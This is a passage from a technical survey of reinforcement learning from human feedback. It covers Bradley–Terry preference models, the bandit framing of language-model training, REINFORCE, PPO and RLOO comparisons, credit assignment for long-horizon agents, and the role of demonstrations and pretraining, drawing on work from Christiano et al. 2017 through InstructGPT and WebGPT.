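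This test gave scores an advantage, because it used the exact total reward of each clip, which no person could state. Comparisons still worked better on the robot tasks. The test did not measure how people behave when they give ratings.

Ziegler and colleagues had some experience of that. An earlier version of their system collected ratings from 1 to 10, and they ran into several problems:

- Two good labelers would often use the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert the ratings before combining them.
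- Ratings often bunched around 7 and 8, so a careless labeler could pass quality checks by always answering in that range.
- Ratings drifted during training. As the policy changed, labelers got used to its new output and adjusted their standards.

The drift is the most serious problem for this method, because a reward model trained on both old and new ratings would learn from two different scales. Comparisons mostly avoid it, since the labeler judges both responses at once, by the same standard. The researchers also report that in experiments with synthetic labels, comparisons were almost as useful as exact numbers. They describe this in a footnote and an appendix, without data, so it is more like a practitioner's warning than an experiment.

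More recent evidence points the same way. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. Visitors can choose a winner or vote that both answers are bad, which 17% of them did. The share of such votes rose over time. The study attributes part of the rise to changes in the prompts, the models and the website, and the rest to the visitors. This is an indirect way to measure people's standards, since the rest also includes the effect of anything the researchers failed to measure.

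A comparison also can't show that both options are bad. Perhaps for this reason, Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. trained on comparisons but also collected ratings from 1 to 7 when they evaluated their finished models.

### Do preferences about text fit the model?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a single score and that choices depart from the order of those scores only by chance. The Atari oracle met this assumption automatically because it based its choices on the game's points. Results with the oracle therefore can't show whether the assumption holds for human choices.

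One way for it to fail is a cycle, where judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen even if every individual is perfectly consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three people, which works like this:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three raters compare responses A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters actually split two to one.

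It is harder to establish how often cycles occur with real text, and much of the recent evidence concerns AI judges, which developers now often use in place of people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in judgments of long answers to questions in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an overall rate of 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce cycles a quarter of the time. These rates alone don't refute the Bradley–Terry model, because it also predicts some cycles by chance when responses are close in quality.

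*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) addressed this problem by testing a stricter property. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. In the study, language models broke this rule more than random noise could explain, in every combination of model and dataset. This is fairly strong evidence against a single ordering, but only for the models' own preferences, including their choices in moral dilemmas. The case for cycles in human preferences rests partly on older psychology, such as a 1969 paper by Amos Tversky cited in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*.

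The largest test of the Bradley–Terry model on human judgments is *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predicted, and votes between two models from the same company were 1.12 times as decisive. People compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so a small improvement wins more often than it would against an unrelated model. A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved the error, though mostly by handling ties better, and it hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

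Arena gives one score to each model, whereas a reward model scores each response, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It is still relevant because reward models train largely on pairs of similar responses. Ziegler and colleagues noted that such pairs played a large part in their training, since the responses in each comparison came from a single policy.

Disagreement between people is probably the more important problem. If 60% of labels favor a formal answer over a casual one, that could mean everyone leans slightly toward formal answers, or that 60% of people strongly want them and the rest strongly want the opposite. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairs alone cannot separate such groups and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings, but they split them into pairs and fitted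 one score for everybody, so their reward model could not use the extra information.

### What could replace it

Researchers have proposed several replacements. One drops the score and trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer. Training then has no score to maximize, so it looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example with three people, that policy would give each of the three answers a third of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, a policy that always answered A would score just as well, although two of the three people prefer C to A.

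*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes another approach, which gives each response several numbers instead of one and combines them in a formula that can represent cycles. This needs only a little more computation than a single score. When labelers disagree, some researchers infer groups of labelers from the data and fit a separate model to each group. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also argues that a single reward can't always represent the preferences of people who disagree.

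None of these has replaced the original. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* notes that most reward models still follow Bradley–Terry, including the one it uses, and Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. It is also the simplest way to turn a comparison into the one number per response that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms need. Direct preference optimization, a later method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, still uses the formula.

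## From long episodes to a single response

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reinforcement learning algorithm a number to maximize. In the games, that number scored one step of play, and the agent still had to learn how each action would affect its later scores. In InstructGPT, it scored a finished response with nothing after it, so the algorithm had much less to learn.

### Two kinds of decision problem

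Researchers usually describe a game like Breakout as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. An action affects both the immediate reward and the next state, and so can affect later rewards. In Breakout, a player who misses the ball loses a life and the points the ball would have earned by breaking blocks over the next few seconds.

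Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of games from their 2017 Atari agents, so the agents faced this problem in one unending episode. The discount factor limited how far ahead they planned. By a common rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ plans over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps, or about seven seconds, for the Atari value of 0.99. For the robots, γ was 0.995, which gives 200 steps, or 5 to 20 seconds depending on the task.

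A contextual bandit is much simpler. The learner sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next situation. (The name comes from "one-armed bandits," a nickname for slot machines.) Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT's training setup a "bandit environment." It presents a random customer prompt, takes the model's response, calculates a reward and ends the episode. The next prompt is also random, regardless of the response.

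| | Atari agent, 2017 | Language models, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Where an episode starts | Wherever the last action left the game | A new prompt, unrelated to the last response |
| Length | Unending; 50 million steps in total across 16 copies of the game | 24 tokens for the 2019 style tasks; under 48 for the 2020 summaries; no single length for InstructGPT |
| What happens after an action | The game reacts: balls bounce, enemies shoot | The token joins the text |
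| When the reward model gives a score | After every step | After the last token |
| What the labeler compares | Clips of 25 steps, usually from different situations | Complete responses to the same prompt |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 1 (in 2019 and 2020) |

The number of steps explains only part of the difference. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts a typical RLHF response at around 500 tokens, five times the Atari agent's planning horizon. A response of that length is still easier to learn from than seven seconds of Breakout, because nothing outside the model interferes while it writes and the reward covers the whole response.

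### Why the 2017 labelers judged clips

When play never ends, researchers have to decide how much of it to show a labeler at once. Akrour's group had shown people whole trajectories. Comparing two complete games reveals which went better, but it takes minutes and yields a single answer about thousands of steps. A single frame is quick to view, but a still image of Breakout doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling.

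Christiano and colleagues chose clips after finding that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. A longer clip contains more events, so one clip in a pair is more likely to be clearly better than the other. But the labeler still gives only one answer, from which the reward model has to infer rewards for more steps.

With short clips, labelers spent most of their time just understanding the situation. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes two seconds and judging then takes as long as the clip lasts. Labeling a 0.1-second clip then takes 2.1 seconds and a 1.5-second clip takes 3.5, so the labeler sees fifteen times as much play for less than twice the work. Making the clip ten times longer again would take almost five times as long for, at best, one clearer answer. (The researchers did not publish separate timings for different clip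 lengths.) On Atari, they also found longer clips easier to compare than single frames because the clips gave more context.

The robot agents that learned from single frames did much worse than those that learned from clips. Their labels came from the synthetic oracle, with 700 labels per run and five runs per task, so the test measured how informative the labels were for the reward model, not how easily people could judge frames or clips. There was no equivalent test on Atari, where the reward model already needed four consecutive frames as input.

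Cutting play into clips also affected what the labels meant. The instructions told labelers to judge only what they saw. They were to treat a clip as average play if the player was already dead when it began, but as definitely bad if it showed the death. The fatal mistake might have come three seconds earlier, before the clip began. The labels therefore recorded when something bad happened, and the reinforcement learning algorithm had to work out which earlier action caused it. This is known as the credit assignment problem.

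In the language experiments, the labeler took over most of this work. A person who reads a complete summary has seen how its opening sentence affected the rest, so their judgment includes the delayed effects of every word.

### Why a response can count as one action

InstructGPT's setup was a bandit environment, in which the whole response is one action, but its training algorithm, PPO, treats every token as a separate action. For the simplest kind of policy gradient, the two views lead to the same update.

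Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for a response of *T* tokens, *y*ₜ for token number *t* and *s*ₜ for the text so far, meaning the prompt and the tokens before *y*ₜ. The probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(*y* | *x*) = log π(*y*₁ | *s*₁) + log π(*y*₂ | *s*₂) + … + log π(*y*_T | *s*_T)

Let ∇ log π stand for the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make something more likely. A token-by-token policy gradient moves the parameters by

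*G*₁ ∇ log π(*y*₁ | *s*₁) + *G*₂ ∇ log π(*y*₂ | *s*₂) + … + *G*_T ∇ log π(*y*_T | *s*_T)

where *G*ₜ is the discounted total of the rewards from token *t* onward. If the only reward is *R*, which arrives after the last token, then *G*ₜ = γ^(*T*−*t*) *R*. With γ = 1, every *G*ₜ equals *R*, which can move outside the sum:

*R* × [∇ log π(*y*₁ | *s*₁) + … + ∇ log π(*y*_T | *s*_T)] = *R* ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

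The right-hand side is the update for a bandit whose single action is the whole response. This rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

The result depends on γ being 1. With the Atari value of 0.99, the first token of a 48-token summary would receive 62% of the reward, and the first token of a 500-token answer would receive less than 1%. Discounting makes some sense in a game, where scoring sooner is better, but the opening of an answer matters at least as much as its end. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. both set γ to 1.

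The KL penalty, which discourages drifting away from the starting model, complicates this slightly because it applies at every token. A token-by-token update leaves out the penalties from earlier tokens, since the current token cannot affect them, while a whole-response update includes them. The two updates are the same on average, but the whole-response update is somewhat noisier.

Practical versions also replace *R* with *R* − *b*, where *b* is a baseline. If most answers to a prompt score 1.8, an answer that scores 2.0 should get a push of 0.2, not 2.0. A baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. It also reduces the noise. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that, under suitable conditions, the best baseline is the expected reward for the prompt.

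### What remains sequential

A model still writes one token at a time and cannot change earlier ones. If it begins a summary by naming the wrong person, it has to write the rest with that mistake in place.

The whole-response update gives every token in a response the same credit, so a comma receives as much blame as an invented fact. The update is still right on average, because the comma appears in good and bad answers alike and its credit mostly cancels out, while the invented fact appears mainly in bad ones. But this may take many responses.

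PPO tries to identify which parts of a response affected the reward faster by using a value function, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. Suppose the value function predicts a reward of 1.0 before a summary starts. The prediction rises to 1.1 after the model names the right person, then falls to 0.3 after it invents a divorce. The model finishes the summary neatly, and the reward model gives the summary 0.4. The changes are +0.1, −0.8 and +0.1, and the large drop locates the mistake at the invented divorce.

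A setting called λ controls how much PPO relies on these changes. At λ = 0, each part of the summary gets only its own change. At λ = 1, each part gets the final reward minus the prediction just before it, so the three parts receive −0.6, −0.7 and +0.1, and the opening is also penalized for the divorce. Low values of λ assign credit more precisely if the predictions are good, but misleadingly if they aren't. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95, so their training did not treat a summary strictly as one action.

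The quality of the value function therefore matters. In the 2019 work, it shared a network with the policy. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues gave it a separate network of the same size. Training this way reached a clearly higher reward than sharing but needed more memory. They explain that updates to a shared network can partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

### Sampling many answers instead of training

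Because a response starts from a fixed prompt and ends quickly, a language model can easily generate another. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so there is no credit to assign. Doing the same in a game would require repeatedly playing on from the same exact state, which the 2017 method did not assume was possible.

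Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-*n* with *n* up to 2,048 on summaries from their smaller supervised model. They report that when best-of-*n* and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged the summaries similar in quality, although the PPO model had moved further from its starting point. They didn't publish the data for this comparison. If the result holds, PPO's main advantage for these summaries was that the trained model needed to write only one summary instead of hundreds.

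### REINFORCE in place of PPO

If a response is a single action, much of PPO may be unnecessary. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues tested this in *Back to Basics* (2024). They argued that PPO's safeguards address a problem from classical deep reinforcement learning, where a policy starts out random and a large, noisy update can ruin it. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so they expected noise to matter much less.

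They first tested PPO's components on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The reward rose steadily as they raised λ from 0 to 1, so training went best when it relied least on the value function's predictions of future reward. They then removed clipping, which limits how far one PPO update can move the policy, and found no meaningful difference. Clipping had affected the loss less than 5% of the time.

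PPO can require four large models in memory at once: the policy, the fixed reference model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value network. REINFORCE doesn't need the value network because it uses a running average of past rewards as its baseline.

A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) gets a better baseline by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing each with the average of the others. Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The best response has an advantage of 1.33, because the other three average 0.67. The response that scored 1.0 has an advantage of 0, and the remaining two have −0.67 each. GRPO uses nearly the same idea but compares each response with the average of the whole group. Before GRPO rescales them, its advantages here would be three quarters of RLOO's.

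The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's answers over a reference answer. Pythia, like Llama, is an openly available family of language models.

| Method | Counts as one action | Reddit summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline, λ = 1 | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
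| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | Response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO with four samples per prompt | Response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The middle two rows are close, as expected from the derivation above. The large gap between PPO and everything else is harder to interpret. On the Llama dialogue task, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO. Such short answers suggest that this PPO run went wrong, and a better-tuned run might have closed much of the gap. Ahmadian and colleagues also note that they did not check the results with human judges or study over-optimization. Their experiments are fairly good evidence that simple methods work well enough for short responses, but weaker evidence that PPO is worse.

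### The case for finer credit

The answers in those experiments were a few dozen tokens long, but models that reason before answering generate far more. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The usual reward is a single score at the end for whether the answer is right, and REINFORCE and GRPO apply that score to every token. This has been enough to train strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, but there is also good evidence that assigning credit in more detail helps.

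*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added seven techniques to PPO, most of them meant to improve its value function. They included training the value function before the policy starts to learn and adjusting λ to the length of the response, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). The resulting 32-billion-parameter model beat GRPO and DAPO, neither of which uses a value function, on AIME 2024. This suggests that PPO's weakness was a poor value function rather than the use of one.

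Training a good value function for a language model is difficult, however. *GRPO-λ* (2025) gives two reasons: a yes-or-no reward at the end of a long text offers little to learn from, and the policy is already far better than random when training begins. There are several ways to get finer credit without a value network:

- VinePPO pauses at intermediate points in a solution, samples several continuations from each, and uses the average result as the value of that point. Zhang notes that it improved on PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, at the cost of many extra samples.
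- RED works out how much each token contributed to an ordinary RLHF reward model's score. It improved PPO over giving all tokens equal credit, which is notable because this is the kind of reward that InstructGPT used.
- Process reward models score every reasoning step. One of them, Math-Shepherd, labels a step as correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer.

Researchers who propose a method generally choose the methods they compare it with, and usually run those comparisons themselves, so it's hard to rank the methods. Zhang avoids making a leaderboard for this reason. It's also unresolved why methods as simple as REINFORCE work unexpectedly well on language models. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from standard reinforcement learning that comparing whole episodes within a group generally can't replace a value function.

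Length is probably a large part of the answer. Giving every token in a response the same credit wastes little when the response has 48 tokens and more when it has 23,000. Training can still succeed at the longer length if the model can attempt each problem many times.

### Browsing the web in 2021

Long episodes returned to RLHF even before InstructGPT. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could run a search, click a link, scroll, or quote a passage to use later as a reference. After up to 100 such actions, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. This is an MDP again, since each search determines which pages the model can read next, and the web supplies pages that the model could not have predicted.

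Labelers compared finished answers and the references attached to them, so they didn't judge the browsing itself. The reward model gave one score at the end, and PPO had to estimate how much an early search had contributed to it.

The researchers found that the writing explained slightly more of the variation in scores than the browsing did, even though it took far fewer steps. So after each episode they added 15 more in which the model only wrote a new answer from the same references. This roughly doubled sample efficiency. In effect, they trained the last stage of the long episode separately, as a bandit problem.

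Reinforcement learning still helped less than best-of-64 sampling. In comparisons with the model that only imitated human browsing, people preferred the largest reinforcement learning model's answers 58% of the time. They preferred the imitation model's answers 68% of the time when it used best-of-64 sampling. Nakano and colleagues suggest that sampling did better partly because the web is unpredictable, and 64 attempts let the system visit many more sites and choose with hindsight. They left reinforcement learning out of their main evaluated models because it added little on top of sampling.

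### Conversations

A conversation is an intermediate case between a single response and a browsing session. The bandit setup can handle a conversation by putting the earlier messages into the prompt and scoring only the next reply, but this ignores how the reply affects what the user writes next. A labeler who doesn't see the later turns may prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question, because the question's benefit comes a turn later.

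Training across several turns requires assigning credit to each turn. ArCHer, which Zhang calls an early example from 2024, does this with a value function. In its developers' experiments, ArCHer learned effective multi-turn behavior, while standard PPO with one reward per episode did not.

### Agents that work for a hundred turns

The problem returned at a much larger scale with the tool-using agents of 2025 and 2026, which search, run code, edit files and read the results, typically over 10 to 100 or more turns. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, Zhang reports an average of about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. The token count is about 2,700 times the limit for a summary in 2020. The reward is usually one signal at the end, such as whether the software's tests pass.

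In principle, the equation for a single response still works here. If the only reward comes at the end and nothing is discounted, giving the whole reward to every token the agent wrote is correct on average, whatever the environment does in between. But the updates are noisy, and Zhang estimates that their variance grows in proportion to the number of turns. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes how, in practice, this method rewards useless actions in successful attempts and punishes useful ones in failed attempts. For example, an agent that reads ten irrelevant files and then fixes the bug learns to read irrelevant files. Zhang also describes an "echo trap," in which agents trained this way settle into repeating themselves.

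GRPO also compares each attempt with the average for the starting prompt. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes this baseline because an agent's chances of success change as it works. Suppose 30% of attempts to fix a bug succeed, but 90% succeed once the agent has found the bug. When such an attempt succeeds, GRPO gives the actions after finding the bug a large bonus, although success was already likely. A baseline updated as the agent progressed would give them a small one.

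Zhang's survey counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language models from January 2024 to July 2026, and 31 of them are for agents or for both agents and reasoning. More have appeared since, and they take quite different approaches:

- *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a value function to turn final outcomes into credit for each step. It reports gains of up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate across five agent benchmarks.
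- *GraphHCA* (2026) credits a step according to the ratio between the chance of success after it and the chance before it.
- *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole episode, which is coarse, with credit for single steps, which is noisy. It sets the mixture for each step by how improbable the model found its own response.
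- *RELACE* (2026) compares how likely an action was originally with how likely it becomes once the model knows the outcome. Its authors caution that the resulting score measures relevance in hindsight and not whether the action caused the outcome.

Gains like these are promising but modest. Several of the experiments use models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on simulated household and shopping tasks, so the results don't show which method works best for the much larger agents that companies sell.

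Transcripts also limit what any method can learn. Zhang gives a short proof that when part of the situation is hidden, the text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. One solution is to restore the exact state from before the action and try a different one. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli assumed in 2012 that their simulator could be reset in this way, while the 2017 system did without resets. Restoring the exact state is possible for code in a sealed test environment, but not for a live website.

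### Which of the 2017 problems returned

Language model agents now face delayed consequences, an environment that reacts to them, and an incomplete view of that environment. Atari agents also had a limited view, since they saw only the last four frames. *Self-Credit* (2026) points out that the history of a long task can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once.

Most of the other difficulties have not returned. The 2017 agents were trained on a reward that changed as the labels came in, while a set of software tests stays the same throughout training. Having people judge whole trajectories took too much time in 2017, but nobody has to watch a hundred turns to find out whether the tests passed. A language model also doesn't begin with random actions, as the 2017 agents did.

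People or other models still have to judge tasks that no program can check, such as researching a question or planning a trip, and it is again an open question whether to show them a single step, a stretch of steps or the whole attempt. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes a recent method by Liu and colleagues that learns rewards for single steps from preferences between whole trajectories. The 2017 reward model similarly learned rewards for single steps from preferences between 25-step clips, but each preference now has to cover the entire task.

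## Starting from a trained policy instead of a random one

A labeler can only compare what the agent does. If an agent never reaches the first treasure in a game, no clip shows a treasure, and comparisons can't teach the reward model that treasure is valuable. The 2017 agents started from random networks, so they faced this problem in every game. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues started from a policy that had first imitated an expert player, and from 2019 the language experiments started from pretrained models.

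### What a random policy shows the labeler

A random policy visits few kinds of situation, so its clips look alike and the labeler's choices carry little information. The reward model trained on those choices then does little to push the policy toward new situations. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so a high proportion of the synthetic oracle's labels were ties.

A human labeler could do better by favoring clips that show promising exploration. This seems to have helped on Enduro in 2017, when people preferred any progress toward passing a car. It backfired in 2018, when the contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The resulting reward models had what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits," which trapped the agent in repetitive behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge the labeler also penalized the agent for dying,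 which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive.

Starting from a random policy is hopeless for text. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹¹³ continuations of 24 tokens, and Ziegler and colleagues' policy wrote 2 million continuations of that length during training. Even if 10⁶⁰ of the possible continuations were acceptable English, a random policy would have a 1 in 10⁵³ chance of writing one on each try, so the labeler would be choosing the best of four strings of gibberish every time.

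### Imitating an expert before learning from comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues used recordings of an expert game tester, three to nine episodes per game. At fifteen steps per second, the recordings range from 12 minutes of play for Breakout and Private Eye to 84 minutes for Qbert. Labeling 6,800 pairs of clips takes about nine hours at their assumed rate, so the recordings took much less human time.

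Their algorithm, DQfD, estimates the value of each action, and it imitates by requiring the expert's action to have the highest value by a margin of 1. Suppose that the network values the expert's action at 2.0 and the best alternative at 1.5. The loss is 1.5 + 1 − 2.0 = 0.5, and training pushes the two values apart until the gap reaches 1. This loss applies only to the recorded steps. Training then went as follows:

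1. The network imitated the recordings for 20,000 batches of 32 steps.
2. The resulting policy played the game, and the annotator (a person or the oracle) compared 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. The reward model trained on those comparisons.
4. The network went through the recordings again, for 60,000 batches. Part of the DQfD loss needs rewards, and in the first pass the untrained reward model had supplied only small random numbers.
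5. The policy played 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. After each round the reward model trained further, with new comparisons arriving throughout.

The recordings stayed in the agent's memory until the end of training, and the imitation loss still applied. In some runs the researchers also generated labels automatically. They paired each clip from the policy's initial play with a random clip from the recordings and marked the expert's clip as better. This turned 500 comparisons into 1,500.

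Six of the nine games had also appeared in the 2017 experiments. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. They compared imitation alone, preferences alone, and the two combined with and without automatic labels. For every setup that used preferences, they tried schedules of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. The full schedule began with 500 labels and spread the other 6,300 over training at a falling rate. They ran each oracle experiment three times and each experiment with human labelers once.

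The table gives average scores after 50 million steps with 6,800 oracle labels. A dash marks a result published only as a chart.

| Game | Expert's recordings | Preferences only | Preferences, demonstrations and automatic labels | DQfD trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
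| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on preferences alone achieved nothing, but adding demonstrations let them learn. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 preference labels beat an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, brought a significant improvement, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

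Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. They scaled each game's scores so that 0 was random play and 1 was the best result from any setup. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the agent's lowest scaled score across the games was higher than its median scaled score with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

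Adding preferences also improved on imitation alone in most games. The paper's abstract gives the number as seven of nine, but the only exception in its results section is Private Eye, where training on preferences seriously damaged the policy unless the researchers added the automatic labels. The researchers counted the agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, though this is less impressive for Pong, where the expert had lost by an average of eight points.

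Demonstrations can also lower an agent's score. In Enduro the expert played relatively poorly, and agents trained with the demonstrations scored lower than agents trained without them. Gradually phasing out the imitation loss raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The method was also sensitive to small visual differences between the recordings and the live game. When the researchers accidentally blacked out the on-screen score in slightly different places in the two, results in the games that relied most on demonstrations dropped to zero.

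### Language models that can already write

In the language experiments, pretraining served the same purpose as the expert's recordings in the games. A pretrained model already produces mostly grammatical text on roughly the right subject, so a labeler can make useful comparisons from the start.

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2 with few changes, none of which showed the model examples of the behavior they wanted. For summarization, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for a summary) after the text and let the model continue. For the style tasks, they first trained it on the collection of books that the story excerpts in the prompts came from. They also lowered the sampling temperature, to 0.7 for the style tasks.

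In the style tasks, an already trained language model learned to write in a chosen style from 5,000 human choices. Labelers picked the best of four continuations, favoring "positive and happy" ones in one task and "vividly descriptive" ones in the other. The researchers then compared the tuned and untuned models on 1,024 new excerpts, with three labelers judging each. The majority preferred the tuned model 88% of the time for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a constable's desk. The untuned model has the constable ask "Hello, can I help you?", while the tuned model has him stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them."

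Training on more than 5,000 choices added little. The model trained on 5,000 choices won 48% of the comparisons for happy text and 47% for descriptive text against a model trained on 20,000. Performance fell only with fewer than 5,000 choices.

This is about as many labels as a 2017 agent received for one Atari game. The amount of training was also similar, since 2 million continuations of 24 tokens make 48 million steps, compared with 50 million in an Atari run. But the language model only had to change the tone of its writing, while the Atari agent had to learn to interpret the screen and play the game.

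These results have limits. The labelers who judged the finished models came from the same company as those who supplied the training labels, a kind of evaluation Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous." They also had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs. Style may be an unusually easy case, because language models can learn to tell positive text from negative text with very few labels. In a test where a program trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labelers, a smaller GPT-2 needed 20,000 to 60,000 queries to do nearly as well as when it trained directly on the program's scores.

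It was less clear whether a language model should also imitate examples of the task first. In 2019 the researchers tried both starts for summarization. The model trained on human-written summaries before reinforcement learning scored higher on ROUGE. But the labelers preferred the model that started from plain GPT-2, choosing it on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles, though this had much to do with its copying whole sentences.

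Later experiments nevertheless began with imitation learning. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned a model on posts from a filtered set of 123,169, each with a summary written by the person who posted it. The fine-tuned model wrote the first summaries for labelers to compare, and both the policy and the reward model started from its parameters.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues needed demonstrations of many tasks, and they first had to find suitable prompts. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions because it wasn't good at following them, so the researchers asked labelers to write the first prompts as well as the answers. They trained an early model on these, and customers then used it and supplied more prompts. The initial shortage of instructions was another exploration problem, but it came from the users rather than the agent, since they had little reason to ask for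 things the model couldn't do.

The final supervised model was trained for 16 passes over demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. After the first pass it was overfitting, getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen. But further passes still improved its reward model score and its ratings from people, so the researchers kept going. Labelers ranked the models in this order, from worst to best: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, the supervised model, and the models also trained with PPO. Imitation therefore accounted for only part of the improvement, and even a prompt gave a significant gain.

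The 2018 agent kept training on its recorded demonstrations throughout reinforcement learning. The 2020 and 2022 language experiments used demonstrations directly only before reinforcement learning, then used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point.

### How good the starting model has to be

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that scored well, so the model must already produce some good ones. Recent theory uses the term coverage for how much probability a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage is necessary and sufficient for post-training and best-of-*n* sampling to succeed. According to this theory, next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage as a side effect, although a model's average prediction error can be a poor guide to how well it will do after post-training.

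In best-of-*n* sampling, if a model answers well with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* answers is good is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1%, 300 samples give a 95% chance of at least one good answer. With *p* = one in a million, the same chance takes 3 million samples. Reinforcement learning also needs good samples, because a policy can't learn from a reward that is always zero.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested how the starting policy affects learning by training models to produce a particular quotation, with a reward only for success. Whether this worked depended largely on how likely the quotation was before training, and models that started with almost no chance of writing it did not learn it. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. Learning stalled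 because the model rarely sampled the complete chain of reasoning needed to solve it. Random policies have the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where they rarely reach a reward.

But good coverage at the start may not last. Best-of-*n* always samples from the original model, while a policy in training samples from its own distribution, which changes with every update. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the coverage that made learning possible survives training. If the policy stops producing some good answers early on, later updates cannot reinforce them.

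### What pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning each contribute

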